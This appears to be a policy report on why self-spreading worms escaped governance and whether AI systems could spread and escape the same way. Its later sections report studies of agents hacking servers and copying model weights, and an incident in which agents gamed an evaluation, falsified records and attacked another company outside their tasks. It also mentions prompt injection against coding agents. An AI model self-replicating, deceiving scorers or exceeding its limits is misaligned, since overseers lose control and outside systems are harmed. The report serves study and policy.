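The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Unlike the working groups before it, it has no end date, so members do not have to spend each mandate arguing about what should replace it. They also lose the deadline that used to push them to agree. The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with a plenary meeting in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. It has two smaller thematic groups, one for specific security problems and one for helping states that lack expertise.

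Its most useful tool in an outbreak is a directory that tells governments whom to call in other countries. In March 2025 the working group ran simulation exercises with it. EU Cyber Direct lists turning the directory into a working crisis line among the most plausible early achievements, along with a shared view of how the norms apply to ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure. A crisis line could help a good deal if a worm escaped, because the government that released it might be able to warn others which flaw the worm exploited. But the line would only help if someone answered, and Lin recalls that the Chinese military several times failed to answer its hotline with the United States, including after a mid-air collision in 2001.

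The Mechanism has no inspectors and cannot investigate an incident, rule that a state has broken a norm or order anyone to act. It also decides by consensus, which EU Cyber Direct describes as a veto for every state, so a resolution blaming Russia for NotPetya would need Russia's agreement. States even disputed how to choose the people who run the thematic groups. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, selected officials from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those arguing that all members should elect or approve them, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

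Outsiders have had trouble getting into the meetings. Non-governmental organisations with consultative status at the UN can attend the plenaries. Others need accreditation, which any state can block without giving a reason. In the first round, states blocked 50 of 92 applicants. López consulted the states that had objected, but none changed its position.

Defenders of the blocking point out that all members agreed to this procedure in 2025, and some argue that it keeps the talks from becoming politicised. Governments are entitled to decide who attends their negotiations. But many of those excluded were network operators and researchers, the kind of people who did most of the work against Conficker, and without them the negotiators will know less about how outbreaks unfold.

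Experts may find it easier to enter the thematic groups, because the groups are informal and López has set up a pool of specialists to advise them. Members disagree about whether the groups' informality allows experts to take part. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*, the groups were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026 to discuss protecting critical infrastructure, so they had produced no results by the beginning of that week. Their recommendations will still need consensus in the plenary.

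López also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct sees an opportunity in this because AI is bringing forms of autonomy that do not fit norms written for human-directed conduct. A word like "knowingly" is already hard to apply when people choose every target. But some states do not want the Mechanism to repeat discussions of AI held elsewhere in the UN.

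### The dispute over a treaty

Russia has never dropped its 1998 proposal, and at the July 2026 session its delegation again called for legally binding agreements. NAIIS, a Russian association of information-security experts, wants the Mechanism to work towards a UN convention and argues that binding obligations could help protect supply chains and stop malicious software from spreading. In the 2025 talks, Russia belonged to a like-minded group with China, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and others.

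The European Union wants states to carry out what they have already agreed, and many other Western governments take the same view. The EU's priorities in July, set out in EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), included applying international law and the eleven norms, and it presented examples of how it was doing so. The question of binding obligations formally remains open, since the 2021 experts noted that states might develop them later "if appropriate".

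There is a good case for a treaty. Unlike a voluntary norm, a treaty obliges a state that breaks it to make reparation to those it injures. Britain could call NotPetya reckless, but it had no specific rule against reckless release to cite. Voluntary norms have also done little to restrain the states that endorsed them. The Ukrainian blackout, for example, happened on the day the General Assembly adopted them.

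Western governments resist a new treaty for two main reasons. They say existing international law already binds states, and a new treaty might suggest that nothing did before. They also distrust what Russia and China mean by "information security". A 2009 agreement between Russia, China and four Central Asian states defined information war to include "mass psychologic brainwashing" as well as damage to computers. A treaty with a similar definition could give governments a legal basis for censoring foreign news. Lin traces much of the deadlock to this disagreement about content.

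Russia might not keep such a treaty. Western governments hold it responsible for the most destructive worm so far, and a state that denies releasing a worm can just as easily deny breaking a treaty. The United States is also open to suspicion, because it asks others to follow norms on software flaws and malicious tools after hoarding EternalBlue and losing control of it.

For escaped programs, the wording of a rule matters more than whether it is binding. Lin concludes that the 2009 agreement, although binding, does not require its members to refrain from any particular action. A 2015 agreement between Russia and China seems stricter. The legal scholar Elaine Korzak notes that it could be read as forbidding the two countries to attack each other's computers, though even that would not clearly cover a worm aimed at someone else. If states made the eleven norms binding, the words "knowingly"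 and "intentionally" in them would still exclude most accidents. A voluntary norm against releasing a worm without adequate limits would address the problem more directly than a treaty against deliberate attacks.

### Binding rules on crime and exports

Some binding rules exist, but they apply more to criminals and exporters than to governments. The oldest treaty is the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It had 47 parties by early 2016 and has gained more since, but Russia and China never joined. Its members must criminalize acts such as breaking into computers, damaging data, and making or selling tools for those purposes. They must also help each other investigate, although a government may refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty or security.

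Russia instead promoted a UN convention on cybercrime, negotiated separately from the talks on state behaviour. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect only after 40 states ratify it. The convention shows that governments can agree to a binding treaty on computers, at least when it does not regulate their own conduct.

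The main offences under both conventions require intent. Someone like Morris would still be guilty of breaking into computers, because he meant to do that, but not necessarily of the separate offence of damaging data or disrupting computers.

The conventions' larger omission concerns governments. They rely on each state to prosecute people, and no state is likely to prosecute its own intelligence officers for following orders. The American statute used against Morris explicitly exempts authorised law enforcement and intelligence work.

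Export controls apply to tools before anyone uses them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among a few dozen countries to license exports of weapons and sensitive technology, and like the Budapest Convention, it works through national law. Around the beginning of 2014, its members added systems for creating, delivering or communicating with "intrusion software", meaning programs that avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections to extract data, change it or run outside commands. The French company VUPEN, a leading seller of software flaws, responded by selling only to approved agencies in approved countries, so the controls had some effect on open trade.

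Lin points out, however, that the export controls cover the means of delivering a payload but not the payload itself, and did not know the reason for this gap. A company could freely export a program that wipes disks, as long as it included no way to break in. This may matter less than it seems for a worm, because a disk-wiping payload is fairly easy to write compared with a good exploit.

Export controls also depend on exporters applying for licences. EternalBlue was stolen rather than sold before it reached the GRU, and Wassenaar's software controls generally do not apply to programs already in the public domain. China is not a member of Wassenaar either.

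### Why no control body exists

The usual case against a control body is that code is too easy to make, copy and hide, that the same tools serve both defence and attack, that governments want to keep using them, and that inspection would reveal secrets. Lin makes versions of the first three arguments and adds that most uses of cyberweapons are too minor to provoke a taboo like the one around nuclear weapons.

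Hiding code is easier than hiding a bomb programme. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and measure uranium, but the whole Slammer worm was about as long as three ordinary sentences, and anybody could have carried it on a memory card or memorised it. Lin notes that a control body would have few choke points at which to intervene, because computers are everywhere and there are many ways to learn the necessary skills.

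The ease of hiding code is a strong objection to a body that would search for secret weapons, but not to one that would investigate outbreaks, because a worm that escapes is no longer hidden. Symantec could examine thousands of samples of Stuxnet without anybody's permission. The objection also applies less to the most ambitious weapons. Israel reportedly tested Stuxnet on centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site, and a test plant like that is harder to hide than a file.

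Defenders also use some of the same tools as attackers. Companies hire people to find weak points in their networks by breaking in, which requires working exploits. Security researchers complained that Wassenaar's rules on intrusion software would make them apply for a licence before warning a foreign company about a flaw. In 2017 the members exempted flaw reporting and incident response.

Chemical weapons control faces the same difficulty, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention judges them by purpose and quantity, and its inspectors visit ordinary factories. Self-spreading programs should be easier to classify than exploits in general, since defenders seldom need to release one on other people's computers, and the Welchia worm showed how badly that can go. A rule against uncontrolled spread would therefore affect almost no defensive work.

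Government self-interest is a more serious obstacle. Lin writes that cyberweapons are useful for spying, which international law does not forbid, and for attacks that a state can plausibly deny. In 2015 the US Defense Department published a strategy that openly provided for their use in war. In 2013 Congress had told the president to develop a policy to control the spread of cyberweapons, but by April 2016 the administration had not produced the report that Lin expected.

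Governments could still give up uncontrolled cyberweapons and keep the targeted tools they use every day. Lin observes that armies long saw little value in biological weapons because they were unpredictable and could harm the side that used them. A worm like NotPetya, which hit Russia's state oil company, has the same drawbacks. Major worms have become so rare that governments would lose little by giving them up, but for the same reason few governments feel any urgency about creating an institution to deal with them.

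Lin's point about minor uses has a similar answer. States could define a threshold by results, since it would be absurd to call in international inspectors over every stolen password. The threshold could be, for example, a worm that disables computers in a certain number of countries.

The remaining problem is secrecy. Lin observes that an attacker can often use a given cyberweapon only once, because using it reveals the flaw and the victim then repairs it. Showing a zero-day to an inspector carries much the same risk, though Lin does not make this argument. Unlike a missile, an exploit may stop working after a foreign official has seen it. The body's own files would also be a very attractive target for thieves, and even the NSA failed to protect its files.

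The precedents are mixed. Chemical weapons inspectors work under rules that let a factory protect trade secrets unrelated to weapons, but a cyberweapons inspector would need to see the secret itself. States banned biological weapons in the 1970s without creating an inspectorate, so a ban is possible without a control body, though the main Soviet programme continued in secret. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared exposing its biodefence work and companies' secrets.

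Together these claims explain fairly well why nobody inspects stockpiles of cyberweapons, but not why nobody investigates outbreaks, since by then the code is out and the flaw is usually known. The obstacle to investigating outbreaks is mainly political, because governments do not want an outside body to judge their operations, and under the consensus rule any one of them can prevent it. Proposals for an independent attribution organisation met much the same resistance.

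A control body could have done very little about NotPetya after its release. Even if it had identified Sandworm within hours and ordered Russia to recall the worm, Sandworm had no known way to recall it or restore the files. To prevent the damage, the body would have had to check the worm's limits before its release, which is the kind of inspection governments have most reason to refuse.

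## Whether AI systems can spread and escape in the same way

Past worms followed instructions that programmers wrote before releasing them. An AI system might instead work out how to get into each computer it reached. To copy itself, the system would have to move its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another machine and run them there. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw the copies people already have.

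In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks involved in self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and moving model weights. They concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving fast. In 2026, three groups tested the whole process of self-replication.

### From single steps to working copies

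In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools and act over many steps without a person directing each one. In each trial, they told an agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The agent had to find the server's weakness itself. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

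| Model | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (August and November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

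Air and colleagues report the rates in the middle column, which leave out trials where the model refused. This greatly raises the rate for Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of 124 trials. People who hold a model's weights can often train its refusals away, so the higher rates better indicate what a determined attacker could achieve. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen's instead. Their results therefore measure skill at breaking in and installing a model, and do not show that Claude could copy itself.

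The copies could also make further copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and did not intervene again. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, the new copy did the same in Finland, and the next did so in India. Each machine had a different weakness. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the test. Palisade's researchers, cited in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, say that shutting down such a chain would be a "jurisdictional nightmare". The slow removal of PlugX, country by country, suggests they are right.

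Most attempts by open-weight models still failed. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 19% against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. A worm can keep spreading despite a low success rate, as long as each copy makes, on average, more than one other copy before somebody removes it. Code Red, for example, spread even though it needed about 12,000 random guesses to find each vulnerable machine.

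The study's main limitation is that its targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness and no other defences, and nobody was trying to stop the agent.

### Why one patch no longer stops the spread

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm on a more varied network. They built the worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models. Their isolated network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They gave each machine weaknesses common in real company networks.

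Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and put copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The chains of copies averaged about five generations and reached seven at most. They also report that the worm broke into 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be the share of the weaknesses the worm identified that it then exploited.

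A classical worm has a fixed set of ways to break in, and defenders can block them all once they know them. The AI worm examined each machine, chose an attack to suit it, and tried another if that failed.

Suppose that a network's computers can have ten different weaknesses, and that each weakness is present on 10% of them, independently of the others. A classical worm that exploits one weakness can infect 10% of the computers. A worm that can exploit all ten can infect

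1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

If every owner then patches the first flaw, the classical worm has nowhere to go. The other worm can still infect

1 − 0.9^9 = 61%.

The true gap would be smaller, because real weaknesses tend to cluster on neglected computers and no model would find all of them. But the example shows why patching a single flaw, which was enough against Code Red, would hardly slow such a worm.

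New flaws could also become dangerous sooner. The worm exploited three flaws that were disclosed in 2026, after its model's training had ended, by reading the security advisories during the attack. WannaCry and NotPetya used a flaw that Microsoft had patched months before they spread. If a worm can turn an advisory into an attack within days, owners who patch monthly will often be too late.

A weak point of this design is that only machines with a GPU could run the model, so copies on smaller devices had to send their questions to one of those machines. Guan and colleagues stress that there is no single control point to remove, since every infected machine with a GPU can run the model independently. But in an ordinary office with few GPUs, disconnecting the machines that have them might disable most of the copies. Keeping parts of a network separate would also help, as it did for WPP during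 NotPetya.

The experiment could not show how the worm would do against people trying to stop it. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so it was easier to detect than a criminal's version would be, but they had also planted weaknesses throughout the network for it to exploit.

### A worm on television boxes

Powerful GPUs are mostly in data centres, whose operators can monitor them and switch them off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of the AI company Anthropic asked whether a model could spread without using data centres.

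Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the researchers' two main experiments. In the first, they bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, across them. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but the boxes could run it together. The model produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that rate, a 400-token answer, or about 300 words, takes 17 minutes.

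In the second experiment, they set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an AI worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from China, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Even a fairly reliable model can be expected to have this problem. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and can't correct its errors, it completes the sequence only 36% of the time (0.95^20).

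The small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Their success rate at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. By contrast, each new copy of Morris's worm started without any record of what its parent had done.

Zhou and Freeman have not demonstrated a worm that could spread through people's homes, and they acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The model that completed the whole process was larger than the one on the television boxes, and the models small enough for cheap hardware could not complete it. They project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-replicating models may be possible soon after.

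The smallest models are fast and easy to move, but Saxton's own test shows that they still make basic mistakes. He ran a model with one billion parameters on a cheap home computer, where it wrote about 13 tokens a second, and told it to control only three named devices. It followed most of his rules but also issued a command for a garage light that was not on the list.

### Fifty-five days instead of seven hours

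Zhou and Freeman expect that the number of copies of such a worm would take days to double. To compare it with Code Red, assume a doubling time of three days and the same 360,000 vulnerable machines. In the growth equation, K is then

ln 2 / 3 = 0.231 a day,

and the time from one infected device to half of them is

ln(359,999) / 0.231 = 12.8 / 0.231 = 55 days.

Code Red needed about seven hours.

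| Days since the first infection | Infected devices | Share of the vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | under 0.001% |
| 14 | 25 | under 0.01% |
| 28 | 640 | 0.2% |
| 42 | 16,000 | 4% |
| 56 | 193,000 | 54% |
| 70 | 348,000 | 97% |

The slower pace would give defenders more time to analyse the worm. If somebody noticed it on day 28 and spent a week analysing it, the number of infected devices would grow about fivefold. With Code Red, the number could grow thirtyfold during two hours of analysis. Defenders would also have a better chance of removing infections faster than the worm spreads. At first, each infected device creates K new infections per day, so an outbreak shrinks if defenders remove each infection within 1/K days on average. This limit is 4.3 days for this worm and 33 minutes for Code Red.

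But four days is still very short for a television box. Its owner may never learn that it has a worm, and its maker may not issue updates. Cleaning up Conficker and PlugX took far longer, even though all of PlugX's copies contacted one address. A worm that carried its own model would not need such an address. Defenders could also miss it for the first month, when only a few hundred devices worldwide would be infected.

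Three days is also only an assumption. The worm built by Guan and colleagues spread from one machine to about 20 others in a week. If its growth was steady, it doubled roughly every day and a half. In Palisade's chain, each step took less than an hour on rented servers with powerful GPUs. There are far fewer such servers than television boxes, but a worm that found enough poorly protected servers could spread too fast for a response that takes weeks.

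### What sceptics doubt

It is hard to move a large model across a network unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would need too many resources to feasibly replicate itself. Sending hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would also probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

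This objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for smaller ones. Qwen3.6-27B's 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 140 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Copying them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 72 minutes, or 18 minutes if they are stored less precisely, at half a byte each. A well-monitored company would probably still notice the transfer, but many households would assume someone was downloading films.

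Copies might not need to send each other the weights. In some of Palisade's trials, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had suggested it. Such a download looks more ordinary than a transfer between two infected machines, but the platform could block it.

Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, as saying that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the models, their instructions were to spread, and the target machines did not require a password. Zhou and Freeman had themselves described the results as an upper bound because of the missing password. Their test therefore measured how well a model can install itself once it has access, but provides little evidence about whether it could gain that access.

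But leaving a device unprotected is less artificial than it sounds. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) compares the idea with Mirai, a worm that infected large numbers of cameras and routers in 2016, mostly because their owners had never changed the factory passwords. The other two studies did require the agents to break in, but on more powerful machines. Nobody has yet combined a break-in, cheap hardware and active defenders in one experiment, so the sceptics are right that the studies do not show that a lasting outbreak is possible today, although the results do make it hard to argue that some basic obstacle prevents one.

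Watkins was more worried about people using AI to attack than about AI systems "roaming the internet". But people who release a worm on purpose can lose control of it, as the makers of Stuxnet and NotPetya did. If AI lets more people write worms, more people will write worms they can't control.

### How much AI could add to the risk from ordinary worms

Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate this risk, focusing on what they call elite exploits. These exploits, such as EternalBlue, work on widely used software, give the attacker a high level of access and need no action by the user. Writing one is by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm, so AI help with it could matter a great deal.

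In a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026, cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records first estimated the risk on the assumption that AI would not improve further. They then considered a scenario in which anyone could download AI models without safeguards, and a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, could use them to develop an elite exploit within three months.

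The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled between the two scenarios. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built their own model from estimates of attackers' skill, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. In this model, the first major worm adds about $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year.

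Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to release such worms and how skilled mid-level attackers are, so the results are useful only as a rough guide to scale. The results also assume that nobody restricts the models. The median respondent expected less risk if companies kept the models private and added safeguards, or gave defenders access four months before releasing the weights. Some respondents doubted that four months would be enough. NotPetya supports their doubt, because it still spread using EternalBlue more than three months after the patch was released.

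The forecasts of when AI would reach this level now look too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. At the time of the survey, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Anthropic then developed Mythos, which was much better at both. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, in April 2026 the company withheld a preview version that could find more than ten thousand flaws in networks believed to be highly secure.

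Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. They do not think AI has met their definition yet, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it. Palisade's results give some reason to expect such a model fairly soon, since a small open-weight model did as well in its test as GPT-5.4, which was only two months old.

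### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all three studies of self-replication, researchers told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues say they measured whether models can replicate, not whether the models would try to on their own. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked another company without being told to.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed independent account. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI for six days in total, along with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 8 July OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where some found traces of the others.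 Many of the agents that found these traces had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they were looking for ways to cheat.

One agent used the store to set up a message board. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents soon worked out the codes that would count as proof of success. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes, and they began looking for ways to deceive it or alter the records of what they had done.

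On 11 July this led to an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their logs show that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around, so the codes alone would have been enough.

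METR's evidence has gaps. The researchers relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR states that it cut nothing else important to the conclusions.

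Anthropic had a related problem that summer, when its models broke into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not use a zero-day to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test connected. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. This was closer to an ordinary setup mistake, and less serious than OpenAI's agents getting around the barriers meant to contain them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

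By the four questions, OpenAI clearly lost control of reach, because its agents got into another company's systems. It also lost control of the effects, since it had not wanted them to attack Hugging Face or falsify their records. It does not seem to have lost control of copying. In METR's account, more agents joined because OpenAI launched more of them and the new ones found the message board. METR's main findings do not mention any agent copying its weights to another machine.

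It is less certain whether the agents could have been recalled. The models ran on OpenAI's own systems, so the company could presumably shut them down, which Morris could never do with his worm. Many of the agents did stop early on 12 July, but METR does not know why, so this is poor evidence that OpenAI noticed the attack and ended it. If some of the agents had first copied themselves to outside machines, shutting down the originals would not have stopped the copies.

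The Hugging Face attack therefore involved a loss of control but no worm. It showed that agents may break out of their limits without being told to. The replication studies showed that agents can copy models to other machines when instructed. Neither is evidence that a system has broken out of its limits on its own and also copied a model to other machines.

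## Whether the worms are a sound precedent for governing AI

Nobody has yet seen an AI system escape its developer by copying itself, so anyone planning for that risk has to reason from other cases. The argument for using the worms has five steps:

1. Even skilled makers have lost control of self-spreading software.
2. International institutions neither prevented this nor held the makers to account.
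3. An AI system that escaped would share the features that made worms hard to govern.
4. Where AI differs from a worm, it would be harder still to govern.
5. So the existing arrangements will not be enough for AI.

The history in this argument holds up better than the comparison with AI.

### Did the makers really lose control?

NotPetya did the most damage of the three worms, but it is the weakest evidence that makers lose control of their malware. Sandworm spread a destructive program through software that foreign companies in Ukraine had to use, so it may have accepted much of the harm abroad. If so, NotPetya was a case of reckless use, and its lesson is about punishing governments rather than about malware escaping control.

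The argument holds without NotPetya, however. Morris built a check into his worm to prevent surplus copies, but it failed. Stuxnet is the best evidence that skill is not enough to contain a worm. Its makers spent years on it, capped its spread and had strong reasons to keep it secret, yet it still reached some 40,000 computers outside Iran.

The selection of cases is a more awkward problem, because people remember these worms for getting out of hand. Shamoon stayed inside one company and BadRabbit reached only about 200 targets, but a worm that did exactly what its makers wanted in a few offices might never come to light. The record therefore shows that careful people can lose control of a program, which is reason enough to prepare for an escape, but it doesn't show how often they do or that an escape is likely.

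The makers of all three worms also released them on purpose, whereas OpenAI never meant its agents to leave their test in July 2026. The Xerox worm, which grew beyond an experiment, and EternalBlue, which somebody stole from an agency that meant to keep it, are closer to that kind of escape. Studying only deliberately released worms would teach little about containment or theft.

### Did institutions fail, or did nobody need them?

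The UN norms date from 2015, so they could not have restrained Morris or the makers of Stuxnet. Only the worms of 2017 tested them, which is a very small sample. The record on accountability is clearer. Morris was the only one of these makers to stand trial, and he was tried in his own country under its law.

A defender of the present arrangements could argue that international institutions did not fail, because nobody needed them. Large worms became rare after 2004 without any treaty or inspectors, mostly because of spam filters and automatic updates. This argument is largely right about how often worms occur, but it is a poor answer to the rare worm that gets through. No patch or response team could restore the files that NotPetya destroyed or make Russia pay for them.

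Patching worked because one repair could stop every copy of a worm. It would not stop an AI system that looked for other flaws.

The failure of existing institutions also doesn't show that a new one would succeed. Even a control body with full powers could have done very little about NotPetya after its release.

### Chips, companies and open weights

An escaped AI system would resemble a worm in several ways. It would run on other people's computers in many countries, its maker might have no way to recall it, and anyone who found a copy could keep it. A government that had released it would have the same reasons to say nothing as one that had released a worm.

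The biggest difference between the worms and AI is that training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, while Morris needed only a student's computer account. This makes AI easier to regulate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and a few countries control critical supplies for making the chips. The US and Chinese governments could therefore inspect, license or halt most of this work if they chose to. Lin's complaint that cyberweapons offer few choke points at which to intervene doesn't apply here.

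Training a frontier AI model is a little like building nuclear weapons, which depend on scarce uranium or plutonium, because it requires a developer's largest computers. But a government needs more nuclear material for every bomb it builds, while running another copy of a trained model takes far less computing power than training it did. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) that nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI because they cannot think for themselves, copy themselves or change their own code.

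A company can control the copies of a closed model as long as they stay on its own machines, which is why OpenAI could presumably shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers have less control over open-weight models, because closing the developer would not affect the copies that people had already downloaded. Governments can restrict future releases, but those restrictions cannot recall earlier models. CNAS sees a possible shift toward such restrictions in draft export controls that China has announced.

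The value of controlling chips therefore depends on how long abilities take to pass from closed models to open-weight ones. In Palisade's test of self-replication, a small open-weight model did as well as a closed one that was only two months old. The test covered a single skill, and the delay may be longer for others. But if the delay is usually a few months, controlling chips gains only that much time.

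An escaped copy might also be easier to attribute, because its weights could reveal which model it was. With an open-weight model, though, that would identify the developer rather than the person who set it loose.

The resemblance to worms is therefore close for small open-weight models and much weaker for the largest closed ones.

### The 1988 worm with two new abilities

To see what would change after an escape, we can imagine Morris's worm with two added abilities. It can find new flaws in the software it encounters, and it can avoid removal by hiding from administrators and surviving a restart. It is otherwise the same, so it still runs only on VAX and Sun 3 computers, accepts no commands and overloads the machines it infects.

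| Past remedy | Effect on the altered worm |
|---|---|
| Repairing sendmail and finger | Closes two ways in, but the worm looks for others |
| Restarting the machine | No longer removes it |
| Publishing a description of the worm | Still explains how it copies itself, but the list of flaws soon goes out of date |
| Blocking the addresses it contacts, as with Conficker | No use, because it takes no orders |
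| Prosecuting Morris | Still possible, but stops no copies |
| Disconnecting a machine | Works until the machine goes back on the network |
| Erasing the disk and reinstalling clean software | Removes the worm, but it can come back |
| Using other kinds of computer | Still works, because the worm cannot run on them |

The most serious loss is that repairs no longer last, because a cleaned machine is immediately vulnerable to the altered worm again. In 1988, a machine with all the right repairs and good passwords was safe from the worm, so the number of vulnerable machines kept falling and the outbreak was bound to end even if administrators worked slowly.

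The growth equation for Code Red shows how much this matters. As before, a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, and K is the number of new machines that one infected machine infects per day at the start. Let r be the rate of cleaning, so that administrators take 1/r days on average to clean an infected machine. Then

da/dt = K a (1 − a) − r a.

The outbreak levels off when new infections and cleanings balance, which happens at

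a = 1 − r/K.

Suppose that K is 6 and that administrators need eight hours to clean a machine, so r is 3 per day. Then half of the vulnerable machines (1 − 3/6) stay infected indefinitely. If the worm hides well enough to double the cleaning time to 16 hours, the share rises to 75%. To end the outbreak, administrators would have to clean each machine within four hours on average.

This is an extreme case, because it assumes that the worm never runs out of flaws to exploit. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested had part of the first ability, on a network full of planted weaknesses. It lacked the second because they gave it no means of hiding.

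The other way to end such an outbreak would be for everyone to disconnect and rebuild their machines at the same time. That might just have been possible in 1988, on a research network of 60,000 computers, although one missed machine could have restarted the outbreak. Nobody could order it on today's internet, and response teams have never had the authority to insist on it. A general shutdown works only if nearly everyone takes part, whereas a patch protects the machine that receives it even if most owners ignore the advice, which is why volunteers could do so much against past worms.

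### AI on the defenders' side

The thought experiment is unfair in one respect, because it gives the worm new abilities but leaves the defenders with telephones and email, when real defenders would have AI too. AI that can find flaws to exploit can also find flaws to repair. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects the balance between attackers and defenders to depend partly on how far defenders adopt AI, especially for critical infrastructure. The Foundation for American Innovation points to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic brought technology companies together to strengthen their critical software with its Mythos model.

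Software makers have an advantage because they have the source code and can search a program for flaws before they release it. If they found nearly all the serious flaws first, the altered worm would have few new ways in, and cleaned machines would mostly stay clean.

But Microsoft had already patched the flaws behind Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya when those worms spread, so finding the flaws was not what held defenders back. Someone still has to install a patch, and for an old television box there may be nobody who will. Defensive agents also give attackers a new target. The panel cites research in which attackers hid instructions in documentation and code, tricking widely used AI coding agents that read them into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

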